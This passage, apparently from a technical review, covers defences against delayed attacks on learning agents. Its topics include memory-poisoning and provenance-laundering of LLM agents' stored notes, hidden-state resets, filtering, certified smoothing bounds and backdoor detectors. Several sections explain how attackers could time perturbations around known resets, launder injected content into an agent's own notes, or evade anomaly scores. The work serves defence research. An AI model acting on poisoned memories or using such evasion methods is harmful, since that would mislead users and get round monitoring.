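| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The difference was not statistically significant until the 75% mark. Lee concludes that the runs drifted apart gradually and that no single wrong step near the start decided the outcome. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

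That effect is too weak to cause runaway failure by itself. If each call depended only on the one before, the increase would be multiplied by 0.227 at each further call, as in the one-number memory with a = 0.227. It would fall to 5.2 points after two calls and 1.2 after three. Something else must sustain the drift, perhaps the files and messages that the wrong calls leave behind.

The evidence against early mistakes is also limited, because the measure is based only on tool names. An agent that calls the right tool with the wrong account number would look normal throughout, and false information in its memory can cause that kind of error.

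## Defences against perturbations that act later

A monitor that compares only the present input with the present output cannot detect an input that was altered earlier. When the hypothetical steering controller turns too wide at the bend, the current image is accurate because the attack altered an image from three seconds before. The monitor may flag the steering as wrong, but it cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary error, and blocking the current image would not help.

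Delay also makes the cause harder to find afterwards. With a complete log and a good simulator, an investigator could rerun the drive 61 times, blanking a different earlier image each time, but this might fail if the attacker had altered several images that work together. Stored notes are easier to test because an investigator can remove them. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the model's input in their MemPoison benchmark, between 89% and 96% of the wrong answers became correct. They knew which records to remove, but an investigator who did not would need 20 tests to try each of 20 retrieved notes, and another 190 to try every pair.

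The delay between a perturbation and its effect gives the defender time. Anything that erases the perturbation's influence during that delay prevents the harm, even if nobody detects the attack.

### Filtering and checking inputs

A filter that treats every input in the same way does not depend on knowing when an attack occurs. In their ARB4WM benchmark for agents with world models, Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and added random noise. They measured recovery as

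(score with defence − score without) / (clean score − score without)

where the first two scores are under attack. If an agent scores 900 normally, 400 under attack and 600 under attack with a filter, the recovery is 0.4. A negative value means that the filter did further damage.

Against perturbations computed for the undefended agent, compression and median filtering worked best, but recovered only part of the lost performance. Random noise recovered less and sometimes made performance worse. The attacker then adapted by including the filter in the gradient calculation, using an approximation where the filter had no usable gradient. Compression and median filtering lost more of their benefit than noise did, though noise had provided little benefit to begin with. Filtering helped most when a robot had to slide a plate, and least when an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, perhaps because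 smoothing blurs the thin pole.

ARB4WM includes attacks that stop halfway through the episode, but it does not break down its defence results by timing. The results show how well filters limit damage overall, but not whether they prevent harm after the attack stops.

Another option is to compare each input with a prediction, as innovation-based detectors do. This check is most likely to detect the attack during the attack window. It may also detect it later if the corrupted memory makes wrong predictions about clean inputs. For example, if an altered image shifts the controller's estimate of its position by 30 centimetres, the next accurate image will disagree with that estimate. The alarm would then flag the clean image, and discarding that image would preserve the error.

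Some corrupted memories do not produce such a disagreement. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues imagine a robot whose internal state loses the location of an obstacle that is out of view. The world model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it. No camera image contradicts the prediction until the obstacle comes back into view, when the robot may have too little time to stop.

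ARB4WM did not test a consistency check, but it did test an attack that aims to create a mismatch between the hidden state and the world model's predictions. That attack was the most damaging in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with 32 for the attack on the agent's reward estimate. An attacker can therefore do great damage without aiming for a mismatch, although the attack may still cause one.

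### Resetting the hidden state

Resetting the hidden state to its starting value erases any influence an attack has had on it. Suppose the steering controller resets every R steps and the attacker needs an altered image to affect the steering 61 steps later. If R is 40, at least one reset always falls in between, so the attack cannot work through the model's memory. If R is 100, the influence survives when the altered image appears at any of 39 out of every 100 steps, and an attacker who knows the schedule can insert the image just after a reset.

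Random resets prevent this, but they don't guarantee a limit on how long the influence lasts. With a 1-in-40 chance of a reset at each step, the influence survives 61 steps with probability (39/40)⁶¹, or about 21%.

| Resets | Survival, attacker ignorant of the schedule | Survival, attacker knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Every 40 steps | 0% | 0% |
| Every 100 steps | 39% | 100% |
| At random, 1 step in 40 | 21% | 21% |
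| At random, 1 step in 100 | 54% | 54% |

Resetting the controller's memory also erases useful information. If the controller needs ten images to estimate its speed, a reset every 40 steps leaves it with an incomplete estimate a quarter of the time. With the same reset interval, it cannot perform a task that depends on something it saw 60 steps earlier.

The controller could avoid the gap by feeding its last m images through the network again after each reset. But if one of those images is altered, it re-enters the memory and stays there until the next reset, so an alteration can survive for just under R + m steps. With R = 40, replaying 10 images keeps this below 50 steps, while replaying 30 raises it to almost 70 and makes the 61-step attack possible again. The replayed images therefore have to be trustworthy as well as recent, for example because a second sensor confirms them.

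Faster forgetting is a milder defence than a reset. In the one-number memory, lowering a from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the share of a change that remains after 60 steps from 55% to 5%. An attacker can compensate with a perturbation about twelve times as large, if the budget allows it. Faster forgetting also gives little protection to a memory with two stable values, while a reset works on both kinds.

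None of these measures can undo a change in the environment. For example, resetting the model that controlled the patched robot arm would not have put the arm and the objects back in place.

No one seems to have tested resets against delayed evasion attacks on policies. The closest evidence is a cache-swapping experiment by Dobre and colleagues, in which the attack never worked when the first turn's cache came from the unaltered image. Swapping in that cache amounts to recomputing the state from trusted history, but it requires a clean copy of the image.

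### Vetting stored memories

Deleting all of an agent's notes would be the equivalent of a reset, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping them. The defender therefore has to decide which notes to store and which to use. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in Gao and colleagues' tests, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single false record | Split conclusion | Conditional record |
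|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter out unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Check consistency before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Accuracy with clean memory stayed at about 94% under these defences. Favouring reliable sources worked well against split conclusions, probably because losing one piece is enough to break the attack. It hardly affected conditional records, which are the closest of the three to a delayed attack. Combining source weighting, consistency checks and filtering of unusual records still let 14% of the conditional attacks succeed. The tests of these defences used records that take effect in a particular situation and did not cover records that have to last through many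 sessions.

### Recording where a memory came from

A filter can miss a harmful note that looks harmless. The note's origin can be more informative than its content, but agents tend to lose track of it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent reads untrusted content and condenses it into a note. The note can keep the part that will prompt a later action but lose the suspicious wording and the record of the source, so it looks like the agent's own work.

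The paper's remedy is to store each note's source, trust level and history of changes. When the agent calls a tool, the system checks the origin of the values used in the call, such as the recipient of a payment. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) extends the untrusted label to notes derived from untrusted content and to the output of trusted tools that merely repeat such content. The agent may still read these notes, but it cannot use them to authorise an action.

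To pass labels on, the system must know which old notes influenced a new one. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) signs every entry cryptographically and keeps a graph of estimated influences between entries. An untrusted label passes along every link whose weight exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a note would inherit a web page's label if the page influenced it with weight 0.8, but not with weight 0.4. The guarantee holds only while every link in the chain exceeds the threshold, so an attacker might try to plant content whose influence the system underestimates.

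Ouyang tested three defences against three kinds of memory poisoning, and only MemLineage reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three. In a separate test on six banking tasks with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack always succeeded without a defence or with signatures alone, and never succeeded with MemLineage. A signature proves who wrote an entry but not where its content came from, and when an attacker's content is laundered through the agent's own notes, the agent is the writer. These are tests against delayed attacks, because memory poisoning separates the attack from its effect. However, the main comparison used a deterministic harness designed to isolate the defence, which is much simpler than an agent in daily use.

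Hereditary labels may also end up on too many notes. If 10% of an agent's notes are untrusted and each new note draws on five of them at random, 41% of the new notes will inherit the label. Checks made when an assistant calls a tool do nothing about false memories that only change what it recommends, such as an invented preference for a brand.

### Training against an attacker who plans

Adversarial training exposes a policy to perturbations while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews such methods, including one that makes the policy's worst action more likely and another that maximises the error in its value estimates. Both choose each perturbation for its effect on the present step. In the earlier three-step braking example, such training would show the model many changes to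 p, which affects the current score, and few to q, which affects only later scores.

Training over whole episodes can defend against perturbations that act later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose learned attacker made simulated runners go backwards, proposed training the attacker and the policy in alternation. The attacker first learns to minimise the fixed policy's total reward. The policy then learns to earn reward while that attacker alters its observations. Because the attacker's objective includes losses later in the episode, it can learn to make early perturbations that reduce reward many steps afterwards.

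During adversarial training, an attacker that is allowed to alter every observation has no particular incentive to delay its effects. To train for delayed attacks, the defender could give the attacker separate attack and effect windows at random times in each episode. No published experiment seems to have done this. The defence would also have no guarantee, because another attacker might find perturbations that the training attacker missed.

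### Guarantees for single actions

A certified defence has a proven limit on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do. One kind of certificate shows that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the policy's action at a given step. If this holds at every step for a policy without memory, and the attacked and clean runs use the same random draws, the two runs are identical and the attack can have no delayed effect.

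In practice the certificate may fail at a few steps, and one failure is enough to let an attacker change everything that follows. If the only uncertified step is at a fork in a corridor, the attacker can send the agent to the wrong room even though every other action is certified.

Certificates for single actions can also miss changes stored in a model's hidden state. In the braking example, changing q at step 1 leaves the action at step 1 unchanged, so a certificate for that action is correct. But the change enters the hidden state and can make the model brake at step 3. A certificate for step 3 that covers only changes to the current input holds only if the hidden state has not been perturbed.

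*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both actions and total rewards. For actions, the method averages the policy's action values over noisy copies of the input. Averaging limits how quickly the values can change as the input changes, so the gap between the best and second-best action's values gives a radius within which the choice cannot change. For rewards, one version of the method searches through the action changes that an attacker could cause and follows their consequences. This search can account for a changed action that reduces the agent's reward much later. It can also become very large, since two possible actions at each of ten steps give 1,024 sequences.

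### A guarantee for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. The guarantee works as follows:

1. At every step, the smoothed policy adds fresh random noise to each number in its observation. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
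2. The defender picks a yes-or-no outcome for the whole episode, such as a total reward of at least 15, and plays many episodes without an attack to estimate its probability p.
3. The attacker may choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, provided that √(‖η(1)‖² + ‖η(2)‖² + …) ≤ B.
4. If the attacker fixed all perturbations in advance, they would only shift the distribution of the noise by a distance of at most B. An attacker who reacts to earlier noise can also change its shape, which invalidates the standard proof for image classifiers. Kumar and colleagues prove that the same bound still holds. Their worst case is an attacker who adds all of B to the first number in the first observation.
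5. That case reduces to comparing two normal distributions whose centres are B apart, and it gives

P(outcome under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For p = 0.95 and B = σ, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the bound is Φ(0.645), or 74%.

| B/σ | Guaranteed if p = 95% | Guaranteed if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 97% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
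| 2 | 36% | 63% |

The bound covers delayed effects because the budget and the outcome are both measured over the whole episode. It still applies if the attacker uses the whole budget B at step 0 and the effect appears much later. The proof allows the agent and the environment to depend on their entire history, so the bound holds whether the influence persists in the agent's hidden state or in the state of the environment, such as the position of a car. Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound is tight by constructing a case in which the attacker achieves it while changing only the first observation.

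A defender could also certify an outcome other than reward, such as "the car stays in its lane from step 61 to step 70", so that the guarantee covers the effect window itself. If the smoothed controller keeps the car in its lane for those steps in 99% of unattacked runs, it will do so in at least 91% of runs under any attack with B = σ.

The method bounds an average score by applying the same inequality to every possible threshold and combining the results. The estimates come from 10,000 episodes, so the measured distribution is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence.

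Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, the Atari game Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was better than the undefended agent's measured performance under attack. That attack perturbed a step only when it could make the agent take a much worse action immediately, so the experiments did not include a delayed attack. The attack could alter each frame only once, on arrival, and the alteration then stayed in the frame stack that served as the agent's memory. None of the agents had a recurrent network.

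Kumar and colleagues report that the guarantee does not scale with the length of the game, and their results for a full game of Pong were much less useful. The guarantee is also weak against small changes to many pixels. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 frame by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.84. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 0.84 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would hide almost everything in the picture.

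### Later certificates

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the budget for the whole sequence but calculates the bound by optimisation. According to Li, Panda and Xiang, it extends the guarantee to other norms, including the l0 norm, which counts how many numbers the attacker changes. This norm suits an attacker who alters one small part of one observation and then waits.

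Smoothing also lowers performance when there is no attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that a smoothed agent's guaranteed return is far below what the same agent earns without noise, and proposes a training method to raise it.

Li and colleagues certify a different quantity, because an average can hide rare disasters. For a total reward X, they use

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0

which is close to the mean minus a penalty for variance when β is small. Suppose one policy always earns 80, and another earns 100 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second has the higher mean, 90 against 80. With β = −0.05, its value is only 45, while the first policy's is still 80. This measure suits a delayed attack that leaves most runs unharmed and ruins a few.

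In experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. Too much aversion lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious. As with the other certificates, the bound covers delayed attacks within the budget, but the experiments did not test a specific delayed attack.

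### Watching behaviour as it happens

The defences so far act before the harm begins. *BehaviorGuard* watches for the harm itself, in policies that may contain a backdoor. At each step it compares the probability pₖ of each action with its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ in clean runs:

score = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Suppose a policy normally assigns its two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it now assigns them 0.4 and 0.6, the score is ½(9 + 9) = 9. A score above the 95th percentile of clean runs counts as abnormal. After five abnormal steps in a row, the guard begins replacing the policy's action with the most common action at that step in clean runs. It makes each replacement with probability one half.

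The table gives average game scores, or win rates for the two contests, over 1,000 rounds.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

The guard also worked when the trigger was a patch that appeared in a different corner of the screen at each of four successive steps. The guard recovered 98% of the lost performance, compared with 88% for SHINE, a defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. Preparing and running the guard took 35 minutes, while SHINE took almost seven hours.

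In all these tests the misbehaviour followed the trigger directly. But the guard does not rely on detecting the trigger, so in principle its effectiveness depends on how long the abnormal behaviour lasts, not on the length of the delay. An effect window of four steps would end before the guard could respond. In a window of ten abnormal steps, the first four actions would go through, and the guard would replace about half of the other six, leaving seven wrong actions on average.

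The score could also miss a wrong action that is common elsewhere, because it compares the current probabilities with averages over whole runs, not with what is normal in the present situation. If an agent often turns left, one left turn at the wrong junction would not look abnormal. The researchers did not test an attacker who deliberately keeps the score low, and they name this as future work.

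### Looking for triggers in advance

*Plan2Cleanse* searches for a backdoor before the policy's deployment. It treats the search as a planning problem in which a simulated opponent looks for a sequence of moves that lowers the agent's reward. The search builds a tree of possible sequences, sometimes trying a random move and otherwise trying moves near the best one found so far. It needs a simulator but no access to the policy's weights.

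The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier defence that trains a separate policy to probe for triggers. In the wireless network simulator, some backdoors responded to their triggers more reliably than others.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, two-legged | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
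| Race, four-legged | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, high response | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderate response | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, minimal response | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies. It can still miss rare ones, because no search of this kind covers every sequence.

These backdoors also acted immediately. The search adds up the agent's losses over a limited number of simulated steps, so it can find a delayed backdoor only if those steps extend past the delay. If the harm starts 60 steps after the trigger, a search that stops after 20 will score the right sequence no higher than a harmless one. The search can simulate more steps, but each attempt then takes more computation. The paper reports good results with short simulations, as one would expect for backdoors that act at once.

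Once the policy is in use, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's moves with the triggers it has found. When a move matches a trigger, it simulates several alternative actions and replaces the agent's action with the best one. This raised the agent's win rate in the two-legged race from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than a clean agent's 47.0%. In the four-legged race, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

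In the two races, each simulation covers only four steps. If a backdoor acted 60 steps after its trigger, all the simulated futures would look normal and would give the method no basis for preferring a different action. Even a different action would leave the trigger in the policy's hidden state, and it would still be there when the opponent's moves stopped matching a known trigger and the method returned control to the policy. A defender could use the delay to reset the hidden state as soon as a known trigger appeared, before the backdoor acted, but the paper does not test combining the method with a reset.
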